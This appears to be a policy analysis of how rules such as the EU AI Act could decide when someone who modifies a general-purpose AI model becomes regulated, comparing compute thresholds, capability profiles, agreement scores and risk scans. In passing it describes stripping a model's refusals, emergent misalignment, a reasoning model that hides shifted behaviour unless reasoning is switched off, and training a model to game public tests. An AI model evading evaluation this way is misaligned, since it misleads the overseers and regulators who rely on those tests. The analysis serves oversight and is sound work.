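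Warnings from upstream developers are less burdensome. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers explain which modifications are likely to raise risk and, where possible, notify modifiers whose changes appear to have done so. They compare this to American rules on food additives, which require manufacturers to give food producers directions for safe use. A modifier who has received a specific warning can hardly claim to have had no reason for concern. But developers that want to avoid blame may warn that any fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Although true, this warning would either give every modifier reason to believe that their change raises risk or lead them all to ignore it. Only specific warnings should count, such as a warning that training on more than a certain amount of unfiltered data has removed refusals in the developer's own tests.

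Regulators could also publish signs of unacceptable risk. Williams and colleagues suggest three: an explicit warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in capability on tasks used in high-risk domains, and the use of a substantial amount of compute. The security firm would probably show the second sign, however much compute it used. None of these signs clearly covers the individual unless the upstream developer has warned against removing refusals, so a regulator should add the deliberate removal of safeguards to the list. Such a list makes the criterion more predictable, but it has some of the weaknesses of specific criteria. It needs updating, and modifiers may assume that anything missing from it is safe.

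Modifiers would have little incentive to avoid testing if testing protected them. A law could presume that a modifier had no reason to believe risk had risen if it ran an approved set of tests, kept the results and found no serious problem. A modifier that skipped the tests would not get this protection, but one that found a problem could still get it by fixing the model before release. The hospital would then have a reason to test, if the tests were cheap and could reliably detect a dangerous change.

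## Measuring how far a modified model's behaviour has changed

A regulator could also test a modified model and compare its results with the original's, without relying on the compute used or the modifier's beliefs. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could work under the EU AI Act. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and they do not speak for the Commission.

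The study suggests that whether a modified model counts as a new one should depend partly on how much its behaviour has changed. Moving a model to different chips without affecting its answers would not make it a new model, whatever the move cost. The study offers two ways to measure a change in behaviour directly and a cheaper method meant to predict it.

### Comparing capability profiles

The first method gives each model a capability profile, a set of scores for broad kinds of thinking. The profile covers four domains, which come from a companion study by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*:

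- attention and search: picking out relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria
- comprehension and compositional expression: understanding and producing language or other meaningful content
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and learning from instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning: working with numbers, rules and probabilities

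Burden and colleagues chose these from a list of 14 abilities inspired by research on human intelligence, and they acknowledge that other choices would be defensible.

They recommend scoring models with ADeLe. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* describes it as a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. A model's score for an ability is the demand level at which it gets half the questions right. At each level, the method leaves out questions that demand more of some other ability, so that poor reading, for example, doesn't lower a model's arithmetic score.

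Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the scale so that one person in 10 can solve a level 1 question, one in 100 a level 2 question, and so on. A model whose score rises by 1.0 can then handle questions that only a tenth as many people can solve. The top of the scale is hard to calibrate because finding one person who can solve a level 5 question could require testing about 100,000 people.

The next step is to combine the changes in the four scores into one number. The study considers two ways to do this:

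L1 distance = sum of the sizes of the four changes

L∞ distance = size of the largest change

| Modification | Change in each domain | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain in one domain | +1.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Small gain in every domain | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, +0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Small loss in every domain | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it takes every domain into account and adds up across successive modifications. If one round of training raises reasoning by 0.5 and a second raises comprehension by 0.5, the L1 distance from the original is 0.5 after the first round and 1.0 after the second. The L∞ distance is 0.5 after each round, so it does not reflect the second change. L1 would therefore help with modifiers who train in several rounds, a case the Commission's compute guidelines leave unclear.

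However, L1 counts losses the same as gains, as the last row of the table shows. The study notes that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them, so an L1 threshold could cover many models that have only become worse. A law aimed at added capability could count only the gains.

L1 also adds up measurement errors. If retesting an unchanged model moves each of the four scores by 0.1 on average, in either direction, the average L1 distance between the model and itself is 0.4. Any threshold would have to be well above that.

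### Comparing answers question by question

Two models can have the same profile and still get different questions right. The study's second method measures this with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a score introduced by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA measures agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce:

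CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions goes into the formula. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by both choosing the right answer or the same wrong one:

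expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of options, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. For a well-calibrated model, this average equals its accuracy. If two well-calibrated models each have 80% accuracy on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, the score is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means that they always choose the same answer with complete certainty.

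Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating a modified model as new if its CAPA score against the original falls below a fixed threshold. But even an unchanged model could fall below the threshold, because an uncertain model gets a low score against an exact copy of itself. In an extreme case, a model assigns 80% probability to the right option on every question and splits the rest evenly among the three wrong ones. Its observed agreement with its copy is 0.653, the same as the expected agreement, so its score is 0. A regulator should therefore compare the modified model's score with the score that the original gets against itself. A regulator could also use a simpler version of CAPA that counts only the chosen answers, but the study describes it as less informative.

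The evidence that CAPA captures something important comes from a different setting, in which language models judge other models' answers. Goel and colleagues tested nine such judges and found that they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. This matters for anyone who uses AI to supervise AI, but it doesn't show that a modified model with a low CAPA score is more dangerous.

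Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles over CAPA. The AI Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do, and CAPA depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. But broad profiles may miss the security firm in our example, because finding software flaws is a narrow skill and the firm's training might barely change the four scores. A cybersecurity benchmark would reveal the change, through either CAPA or a higher score. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the choice between broad and narrow measures as normative. For a law about risk, the narrow measures seem more useful, provided the regulator knows which dangerous skills to test.

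### Predicting the change from compute and data

The study's indirect approach avoids testing every modified model. It looks for features of the modification that predict the change in behaviour, such as its cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, or the number of weights changed. The authors do not assume that any of these works. They propose a protocol for finding out:

1. Choose a type of modification, such as fine-tuning with an adapter, and list its measurable features.
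2. Design experiments that vary those features systematically.
3. Carry out the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the distance between each original model's capability profile and the modified one's.
5. If the features predict the distance well enough, turn the threshold for distance into a threshold for the features.

Suppose a regulator chose an L1 threshold of 1.0 and found that adapters typically reach it at 2% of the original compute. The compute threshold for adapters would then be 2%. Other methods would need their own thresholds, because the same compute can have a larger effect with one training algorithm than with another. A single figure, such as the European Commission's one third, would probably not suit them all.

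Regulators could concentrate on a few popular methods, including adapters, distillation and quantization. Adapters make up more than half of the derivatives in Hugging Face's table. One suggested experiment is to quantize GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure the effects. These models are small and old, so the results might not apply to the models that most concern regulators.

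No one appears to have carried out the full protocol. The closest work is *The Geometric Canary* (2026), which measured how much modifications disturb a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while processing text. Averaged over 16 models, 4-bit quantization caused about three times as much disturbance as 8-bit quantization. The disturbance from adapters rose steadily with their rank, a setting that determines how many weights an adapter has. Disturbance also correlated strongly with loss of accuracy (above 0.92 on every measure). Simple features of a modification can therefore predict damage to a model, but it is unclear whether they can predict new abilities.

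For quantized copies, using a proxy instead of behavioural tests may not save much time. *TopoQuant* (2026) compares the internal structure of quantized models with that of the originals. At moderate precision, this comparison took about 15 minutes and the behavioural tests it was meant to predict took nearly 80, so a regulator could reasonably ask for the behavioural tests.

### The missing threshold

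Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set a threshold for any of their measures, because they consider it mostly a policy choice and lacked data on how many existing models each threshold would cover. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't fix one either, and defines a shift in behaviour as a change above a threshold that depends on the measure and the setting.

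Science alone can't settle how much change is too much. But without a threshold, a modifier who has measured an L1 distance of 0.7 still doesn't know whether the law applies. The Commission could collect the missing data by testing a sample of popular derivatives, then publish how many would be in scope at each possible threshold.

### Changes in what a model tends to do

The most serious gap concerns the individual who removes a model's refusals, because this may barely affect the model's capability profile or its answers to ordinary exam questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that a model's capabilities may stay the same while its propensities (what it tends to do) change, and its risk with them. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave this to future work.

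Three of the study's authors have since helped to develop a way of measuring propensities, described by Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More of an ability is generally better, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. An investment adviser, for example, can be too cautious or too reckless. The method therefore gives each question a band, from l to u, within which a model's propensity θ leads to the right answer:

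probability of success ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the parameter a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band. Testers estimate θ from a model's answers to many questions. They could estimate it before and after a modification and use the difference to measure the change. In tests on six families of models, estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks.

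The experiments covered only four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, answering beyond one's knowledge, and a preference for red over blue. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to 28, mostly from human psychology, such as altruism and the need for power. The list does not include willingness to help with dangerous requests. The questions also need more work. When a language model rated the band for each question, its rating matched the intended band exactly for only 31% of them, although it was within one level at both ends for 83%.

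Testing refusals directly would be simpler. If the original model refuses 95% of a set of dangerous requests and the modified model refuses 5%, the difference is clear without a psychological scale. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how to make such a comparison carefully. The test includes 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark, and questions about whether the model seeks resources for itself and accepts being shut down. Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same unmodified model to see how much they differed by chance. He then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

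In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though some dimensions shifted. Regulators designing a legal test should therefore look at each propensity separately. For propensities, L∞ (the largest change in any dimension) may be a better summary than L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), because L1 includes the noise from every dimension that hasn't changed.

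In the other result, a model that can reason step by step before answering seemed unaffected with reasoning on, even when three quarters of its training data was harmful, but turning reasoning off without changing the weights revealed a steady shift in behaviour as the harmful share grew. A modifier who tested the model only with reasoning on, the default setting, could report in good faith that nothing had changed, so a rule would have to require tests in both modes.

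Regulators with access to a model's weights could also measure its internal activity. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) uses this activity to look for signs of altered safety training in 14 models. The researchers originally derived their thresholds from those same models, so the error rate on other models is unknown.

A companion study from the Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks to assess systemic risk. The same combination would suit modifiers. The rules could cover the security firm if its model became much better at a dangerous skill, and the individual if their model refused requests much less often.

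### Tools and scaffolding

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count prompts, tools or scaffolding as modifications to a model, even when they improve its performance. A scope test based on their study would therefore exclude these changes. Ciaperoni and colleagues, by contrast, count a new prompt as an intervention. In their hypothetical example, a medical chatbot recommends immediate help in 90% of urgent cases, but in only 20% after its prompt is changed, even though its weights stay the same.

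The study excludes tools because of how it defines a modification, but the tests themselves could cover them. For example, a tester can give the model a web browser and ask the same questions. Burden and colleagues note that tools can dramatically extend what a model can do, and suggest that policymakers decide which ones it should have during testing. But such a test would measure what the AI Act calls a system, so the law would first need to make system builders responsible for the result.

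The EU already uses a broader comparison for another purpose. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a "similar model" as one with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances (what a model's surroundings, such as its tools, allow it to do). Developers who follow the code have lighter publication duties for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. These developers are already regulated, so a mistaken comparison changes only how much paperwork they do. If the same comparison decided who was regulated, a mistake could leave a dangerous model with no responsible provider.

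### Testing after the fact

A modifier can test a modified model only after making the modification. Williams and colleagues list this as a drawback of every criterion based on the modified model's performance. The security firm could test its model at intervals during training and stop if it approached the threshold, though stopping early might leave the firm with a product that doesn't work.

The testing itself need not be expensive. If our 200-billion-parameter model uses 1,000 tokens on each of ADeLe's 16,108 questions, at about 2 operations per parameter for each token, the total is

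16,108 × 1,000 × 2 × (2×10^11) ≈ 6.4×10^18 FLOP

That is about five times the compute the individual used to remove the refusals, but it costs only around $6 at the training prices used earlier. Testing a model that reasons at length might cost ten times as much. The upstream developer could test the original model once and publish the results. Specialist tests, such as those for knowledge of biological weapons, would cost far more because they need experts.

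Frequent retraining adds to the work because one version's result may not hold for the next. In 2,124 fine-tuning runs, Choi and colleagues found that a training setup never failed on one task but failed in most runs after they adapted it to a related one. To be 95% confident that a setup fails less than 5% of the time, a modifier would need 59 runs in a row without a failure. Few modifiers could afford that many runs, so most would have to test each new version before release.

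Public tests are also easy to game. A modifier who wanted to stay out of scope could train the model to repeat the original's answers to ADeLe's questions while changing its behaviour elsewhere. Regulators would need to keep some questions secret.

### Whether the safety case still holds

Another criterion on Williams and colleagues' list is whether the conditions behind the original model's safety case still hold. A modifier could check only this instead of making a full comparison.

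Suppose the safety case for our base model relies on two findings: the model fails most tasks in a hacking test, and it refuses 99% of dangerous requests. The security firm's changes invalidate the first finding, and the individual's invalidate the second. The hospital and the language firm can check both findings and stay out of scope if both still hold. Unlike a compute threshold, this criterion could sort all four modifiers by their effect on the model's safety.

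This approach works less well if the upstream developer publishes the weights, because a sound safety case for an open-weight model should not rely on refusals. If the developer has shown that the model is acceptably safe without refusals, an individual who removes them breaks no condition of the safety case, and there is little reason to regulate the change. If the developer has not shown this, the problem began with its decision to release the model.

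The criterion also works only if modifiers can read the safety case. Under the EU's code, developers publish only summaries of their safety reports, where necessary, and may remove sensitive details. The security firm can't test its model against a summary that describes the original model's hacking ability as "limited". Developers would also set the conditions, and could write them so narrowly that almost any fine-tuning would break them.

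### Compute-equivalent gain

Williams and colleagues also consider a trigger based on compute-equivalent gain. This is the extra training compute the original model would have needed to match the improvement from the modification. It converts a gain in performance into FLOP, the unit that existing thresholds use.

Suppose the security firm's 1.5×10^24 FLOP of training raises the model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark to the level expected if the original model had been trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP. The original was trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, so the gain is equivalent to another 9×10^25 FLOP. The firm's actual compute is 15% of the EU threshold for this model, but its compute-equivalent gain is nine times the threshold. The same calculation works for tools and scaffolding, which may use no training compute.

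Williams and colleagues consider the measure difficult to calculate and interpret. The modifier needs to know how scores rise with training compute, which usually requires comparing several similar models of different sizes. Upstream developers may have that information, but most modifiers do not. The result also depends on the benchmark, since the security firm's gain could be fourfold in cybersecurity and zero in history. A law using this trigger would have to specify the benchmarks, require upstream developers to publish how their models' scores rise with compute, and cover lost safeguards separately, because the measure would not detect them.

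## Tests that combine numbers with a judgement of risk

A compute threshold misses an individual who removes a model's refusals, and a risk criterion leaves a hospital unsure whether the law applies to it. Combining them might solve both problems, or it might produce a test with both weaknesses. Williams and colleagues have worked out a combined test in some detail, as have Hacker and Holweg, but no legislature has adopted either one.

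### Three questions in order

Williams and colleagues would have a regulator ask three questions about a modifier:

1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier is out of scope.
2. Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, the modifier is in scope.
3. If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the modifier is in scope.

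They first ask whether the original model is regulated, because they want rules for modifiers to reinforce the rules for upstream developers, not to extend regulation to more models. The question is easy to answer, and most people who modify small models could stop there. But the test also exempts anyone who makes an unregulated model dangerous. In the EU, much would depend on what "regulated" means. If it means subject to the systemic-risk duties that start at 10^25 FLOP, a modifier who takes a model from just below that threshold to just above it is exempt. If it means subject to the basic duties that start at about 10^23 FLOP, the same modifier goes on to the next question.

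The wording also leaves a loophole. Suppose one person publishes a quantized copy of a regulated model and another then removes the refusals from that copy. If the person who made the copy was never in scope, the copy may not count as a regulated model. To close the loophole, a statute would have to require that every derivative be traced back to the model an upstream developer first trained.

The question about safeguards is the best part of the proposal. Upstream developers' terms of use typically forbid removing safeguards, but a regulator can't enforce a private contract. This question would let the regulator act directly. The answer depends on what the modifier did and knew, which is easier to establish than whether a risk is acceptable. Williams and colleagues suggest an exemption where the upstream developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards,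 so people could freely remove safeguards from weak models.

"Significant" still needs a definition. A hospital might train its model to discuss lethal drug doses, which the original model refuses to do, because its doctors need that information. This is an intentional change to a safeguard, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it is significant.

The last question is a backstop for changes that add risk without removing safeguards. It uses the published signs of unacceptable risk (an upstream warning, a large gain in dangerous capabilities, heavy use of compute). For compute, Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a "very high" figure, such as 10% of the threshold that brings upstream developers into scope. If that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the figure is 10^24 FLOP, or about 830 billion tokens for our 200-billion-parameter model. This is stricter than the EU's final rule,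 which uses a third of the original model's compute, or at least 3.3×10^24 FLOP for any model above 10^25 FLOP.

(They use 10% in another proposal too, under which upstream developers would block fine-tuning that exceeds 10% of the original model's own compute, or check it more carefully. For our base model that is 3×10^24 FLOP, which would stop the language firm but not the security firm.)

It is unclear whether one sign would be enough. If one is enough, the compute sign works as an ordinary threshold, and the language firm is in scope no matter how harmless its model is. If the signs are only evidence, the firm has to weigh them and guess whether a regulator would agree.

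### What a modifier in scope would have to do

Williams and colleagues propose that the modifier register with the authority, describing the original model, the changes and the intended use. The modifier would also have to show either that the changes do not raise risk to an unacceptable level, for example because the original safety case still holds, or that it has dealt with the risk. It could deal with the risk by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment.

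The language firm could meet these duties easily if it could show that refusals still work in the new language. The security firm could meet them by restricting access to its model. The individual could do neither, because new safeguards would defeat the purpose of the change and access to a public download can't be restricted. The proposal therefore amounts to a ban on publishing uncensored copies of any model that is dangerous without its safeguards, which may well be right but is much stricter than "registration" suggests.

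The paper acknowledges limits to its proposal. Modifiers may be unable to work out their compute, in which case the amount of fine-tuning data could be used instead. The backstop also leaves modifiers to judge their own risk, which the paper defends as necessary because modifications are so varied and change so quickly. The paper says more research is needed before anyone can be confident in the approach.

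### Compute and consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg start from two simpler ways to decide whether a modification is substantial. A regulator could treat all fine-tuning as substantial unless thorough tests show that the risks have not materially changed. This fits the AI Act's focus on risk, but many small companies couldn't do the testing. The regulator could instead treat small changes as insubstantial by default and rely on a compute threshold, which is simple but misses dangerous changes that use little compute.

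Their own "compute and consequence scanning" test works as follows:

1. If the change involves training, compare its compute with the original model's. A change that uses more than a third is substantial.
2. Whatever the compute, scan for consequences. A change that creates or amplifies a major risk is also substantial.
3. Decide which duties apply. A significant change in any risk relevant under the AI Act brings the basic duties of Articles 53 and 54. The heavier duties of Article 55 apply only if the change affects systemic risk.

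Either the compute or the scan is enough to make the modifier a provider, "unless extensive evidence to the contrary is produced". The evidence would presumably come from running the same tests on the original and the modified model.

The paper attributes the one-third figure to the European Commission's April 2025 draft. That draft used a third of the legal thresholds, but the paper describes the figure as a third of the original model's compute. The final guidelines did adopt a third of the original model's compute, so the test still fits the rule now in force.

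Hacker and Holweg object to using compute alone for two main reasons. Some changes involve no training, such as connecting a model to a set of documents or rewriting its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation). Even a small amount of fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They concede that a threshold of one third may look too high, but they can accept a high threshold because the scan is meant to catch what the threshold misses.

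### How a scan works

Consequence scanning is a structured search for the ways a change could affect everyone involved, including people who never use the model. Hacker and Holweg take it from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product or process might fail. The engineers then rank these failures by how severe each would be, how often it would occur and how easily someone would detect it in time.

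Engineers often score each factor from 1 to 10, with a high detection score for failures that are hard to spot, and multiply the three scores. The hospital might score a wrong drug dose as 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which gives 128. It might score help with a nerve agent as 10, 1 and 8, which gives 80. The wrong dose ranks higher, which makes sense for a hospital but not for a law aimed at catastrophes. Hacker and Holweg do not require this formula or set a cut-off for a "major" risk, so a regulator that adopted the test would need to set one. The regulator should probably apply the duties whenever the possible harm is severe enough, whatever the other two scores.

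A bigger problem is that only tests of the modified model would reliably reveal emergent misalignment. The scan mostly involves thinking through what could go wrong given the data and the intended use, and emergent misalignment is dangerous because people who look at the data don't expect it. The scan was chosen partly to spare small companies such tests, though under the proposal a modifier that uses reinforcement learning will typically need test results as well.

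The scan works much better when the danger is visible in the material. Two of the paper's examples are fine-tuning a model on hate speech and connecting one to a nuclear regulator's archive, and anyone who asked the question would notice the problem in both.

### Which changes count as substantial

Hacker and Holweg apply their test to common modifications:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| New system prompt or customised chatbot | Insubstantial, unless it creates a major risk |
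| Retrieving documents from general sources | Insubstantial |
| Retrieving documents from sensitive sources, such as nuclear safety data | Possibly substantial |
| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial, unless the scan finds a major risk |
| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Substantial, even with little compute |
| Large-scale retraining | Substantial |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Substantial |
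| Disabling safeguards by changing the weights | Substantial |
| Distillation or a new architecture | A new model |

Hacker and Holweg would treat a company that makes a change outside the model as a provider only if the risk is truly catastrophic, such as one from nuclear or biological material. In one example, a company connects a model to its maintenance manuals, one of which is out of date, and a worker is injured. The company does not become a provider. The tests in Article 55 would often compare the model's answers with the manual itself, so they would not reveal that the manual was wrong. Ordinary liability law gives the company a better reason to update the manual.

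The table's entry for reinforcement learning is too broad. It suits large projects, since by one cited estimate, all the training after pre-training may have made up 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1. That is two thirds of the compute used for pre-training, well over the threshold. But the same entry covers a small firm that uses a few thousand human ratings to make a chatbot more polite. The text is slightly more lenient than the table, since the firm could avoid regulation by producing evidence that its risks are stable.

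Their rules for changes with mixed effects are also hard to apply. A change is substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk. But it is insubstantial if it reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, provided the reductions matter most for the model's purpose. Suppose the hospital's model makes fewer medical errors and leaks less private information, but now helps with weapons. The change is substantial under the first rule but may be insubstantial under the second, because weapons have nothing to do with the hospital's purpose. Improvements elsewhere should not offset an increase in a severe risk.

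### Lighter duties and small firms

Under current law, a modifier either becomes a provider or has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg propose intermediate duties. Modifiers who make substantial changes would carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while those who make minor changes would need only an internal scan and some documentation. Hacker and Holweg would like the Commission to set this out in a delegated act, a binding measure that fills in details of a law, and suggest that an amendment to the AI Act could give the Commission the power to do so.

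Small firms that mainly customise existing models could rely on scanning, recognised codes of conduct and template documents. This would reduce their regulatory duties but not their liability for harm. Since a firm's size is a poor guide to risk, the lighter regime makes sense only if it simplifies the paperwork and still requires every firm to do the scan.

### Four ways to join a number and a judgement

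A legislature could combine the same threshold and risk test in several ways, with very different results. The table uses a threshold of one third of the original compute. The language firm is above it but has added little risk, and the individual is far below it but has clearly added risk.

| Legal form | Language firm | Individual | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests required | Out | Out | The regulator proves both |
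| Either test sufficient | In | In | The regulator proves one |
| Number as a rebuttable presumption in both directions | In, unless it proves there is little added risk | Out, unless the regulator proves added risk | Whoever disputes the number's result |
| Number as a safe harbour, with a risk test above it | Out | Out | The modifier proves it is below the number; otherwise the regulator proves risk |

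A rule that applies only when both tests are met covers the fewest modifiers. It would suit a legislature that mainly feared burdening harmless modifiers, but it doesn't cover the individual. A safe harbour, which protects anyone below the threshold regardless of risk, gives the same results and differs mainly in who needs good records. If the hospital has lost its training logs, it may be unable to prove that it qualifies for the safe harbour, whereas under the two-test rule the regulator would have to show that the hospital exceeded the threshold.

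A presumption is more flexible because evidence can overturn it. In its April draft, the European Commission proposed to presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP and was not below it, with either presumption open to rebuttal. With perfect evidence, this rule would produce the same results as a pure risk test. But evidence is scarce and expensive, so the threshold determines the result in most cases. The individual would therefore stay out of scope unless a regulator noticed the model and tested it.

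A presumption also needs rules on what evidence can overturn it. The April draft suggested that a developer might rebut it by showing that a model could only write code. Hacker and Holweg object that code runs hospitals, banks and weapons, so a model that can write any kind of code is not narrow. By the draft's logic, the security firm could have rebutted the presumption by training its model only to write code. The European Commission's final guidelines drop that example and treat code as a kind of text.

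The final guidelines also replaced the presumption for modifiers with a weaker "indicative criterion", which leaves the burden of proof unclear. The Commission would probably have to show that the change was significant, even for a modifier above the one-third threshold.

The AI Act still has a true presumption of systemic risk for models above 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider that successfully contests the classification is free of the extra duties from the moment it learns of the decision. If it loses, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. A provider that ignores the duties while contesting the classification therefore risks breaching them.

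The same part of the Act contains an "either" test, under which a model has systemic risk if it meets any one of the conditions in Article 51. One condition is a decision by the Commission that the model is as capable or has as much impact as the most advanced ones. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein design model that took about 10^24 FLOP to train. That is a tenth of the compute threshold, but the Act's criteria for designation include the type of input and output, which the paper interprets as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind.

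### The four modifiers under both proposals

The results below assume an upstream threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so our base model is regulated. Under California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, all four modifiers would be out of scope at the first question of Williams and colleagues' test.

| Modifier | Williams and colleagues | Hacker and Holweg |
|---|---|---|
| A: hospital | Out, unless it knew it was weakening safeguards | Possibly in, for the basic duties |
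| B: language firm | Probably in, because of its compute | In, because of its compute, unless it has extensive evidence of safety |
| C: individual | In, for removing safeguards | In, because of the scan |
| D: security firm | Probably in, because of its model's new capability and its compute | Probably in, because of the scan |

Both proposals cover the individual and probably the security firm, while no compute threshold in force covers either. The firm may also have had to weaken the model's refusals to get it to attack software. If so, the question about safeguards is enough to cover the firm.

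They disagree most about the hospital. Williams and colleagues are concerned with unacceptable risks, and the hospital has no reason to suspect one. Hacker and Holweg also count harms such as discrimination and false statements about real people. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime. They consider that change substantial because a scan would have found personal data in the reports. Clinical notes also contain a lot of personal data, and a model trained on them could attribute an illness to the wrong person. By the same reasoning, the hospital becomes a provider unless it removes the patients' identities first or has strong evidence that the risk is small.

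The scan could bring far more modifiers into scope than the compute threshold does, because many companies fine-tune on emails, customer records or support tickets, all of which contain personal data. Most of these modifiers would pose no risk of catastrophe.

The proposals would also impose different duties on the language firm. Williams and colleagues would require it to register and show that its model is safe. Under Hacker and Holweg's test it would be a provider under the AI Act, so it would also need a copyright policy and a public summary of its 10 trillion tokens.

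### Does an "either" test remain uncertain?

An "either" test keeps most of the uncertainty of the judgement of risk. Modifiers above the compute threshold know they are in scope, but those below it, who are nearly all modifiers, still have to consider the judgement of risk. Even if 1,000 of the roughly 424,000 derivatives in Hugging Face's table exceeded the one-third threshold, which is surely too many, the makers of the other 423,000 would learn nothing useful from it. Most of them want to know that they are out of scope, and they can learn that from compute alone only under a safe harbour or a rule that requires both tests.

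The number is no help at all with tools and scaffolding, so for these changes a combined test reduces to its judgement of risk.

Sun and colleagues similarly object that Hacker and Holweg's categorisation "merely shifts the ambiguity" to the question of which changes are substantial. The table of changes partly supports this objection, because it separates fine-tuning with "minor adjustments" from fine-tuning with "substantial changes", which is the distinction a modifier needs help drawing. But other rows make clear that disabling safeguards by changing the weights counts as substantial and that retrieving ordinary documents doesn't.

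The scan is itself a burden. Hacker and Holweg would require one even for changes to a model's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. A company would have to scan just to learn that it has no further duties. They don't say that a careful scan that finds nothing protects the company if the regulator later disagrees. Without that protection, a company that has done the scan still can't be sure it has no further duties.

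Williams and colleagues' order of questions reduces the problem more. Most people who publish derivatives can probably tell from the first question that the rules don't cover them, since few can afford to run models above 10^25 FLOP. People who remove refusals on purpose then get a fairly clear answer from the question about safeguards. Real uncertainty remains only for those who modify a powerful model, leave its safeguards alone and have some reason to worry about the result. The security firm belongs to this group if it did not change the refusals, and it can afford legal advice.

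A legislature could remove nearly all the uncertainty by copying Article 51 and having an authority decide. Modifiers below the compute threshold would have no duties until the authority designated their model, so they wouldn't have to guess whether the rules applied to them. But the authority would have to find the dangerous models itself among the hundreds of new derivatives released every day. By the time it designated a model, other people might have downloaded it thousands of times, and the decision would not affect their copies.

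## The case for leaving modifiers out of scope

Each scope test so far misses some dangerous changes, covers many harmless ones or leaves modifiers unsure whether it applies. A legislature could instead write no rules for modifiers and rely on upstream developers, the courts and voluntary guidance.

The best argument for leaving modifiers out of scope is that nearly all of them are harmless and many are small. Even a good scope test burdens them, because they have to work out whether it covers them. Williams and colleagues warn that small firms facing high compliance costs may leave the market, or ignore the law because they doubt that anyone will enforce it. If many more companies had to write safety cases, there might also be too few experts to write them, and regulators would have less time to check each one.

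Modifiers also do work that upstream developers can't. A hospital knows what its doctors need, and a security firm may find and fix weaknesses that the original developer missed.

An upstream developer can make a model safer once for everyone who builds on it. A safer release of Alibaba's Qwen, for example, could improve more derivatives than a regulator could inspect. Rules for modifiers would also have the least effect on the worst modifiers. Someone who removes a model's refusals can upload the result under a false name from a country that doesn't enforce the rules, while a hospital that modifies a model will comply at some expense.

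### Duties on upstream developers

Williams and colleagues list duties that would require upstream developers to limit the risks of later changes. Most of these duties work much better when the developer keeps the weights and customers fine-tune through an API.

| Duty on the upstream developer | Fine-tuning through an API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release how modifications could raise risk | Works | Works |
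| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Works | Works |
| Vet customers before they can modify the model | Works | Fails once copies spread |
| Monitor fine-tuning and cut off offenders | Works, with gaps | Fails |
| Cap the compute or data used for fine-tuning | Works | Fails |
| Ban risky changes in the licence | Developer can cut off access | Hard to enforce |

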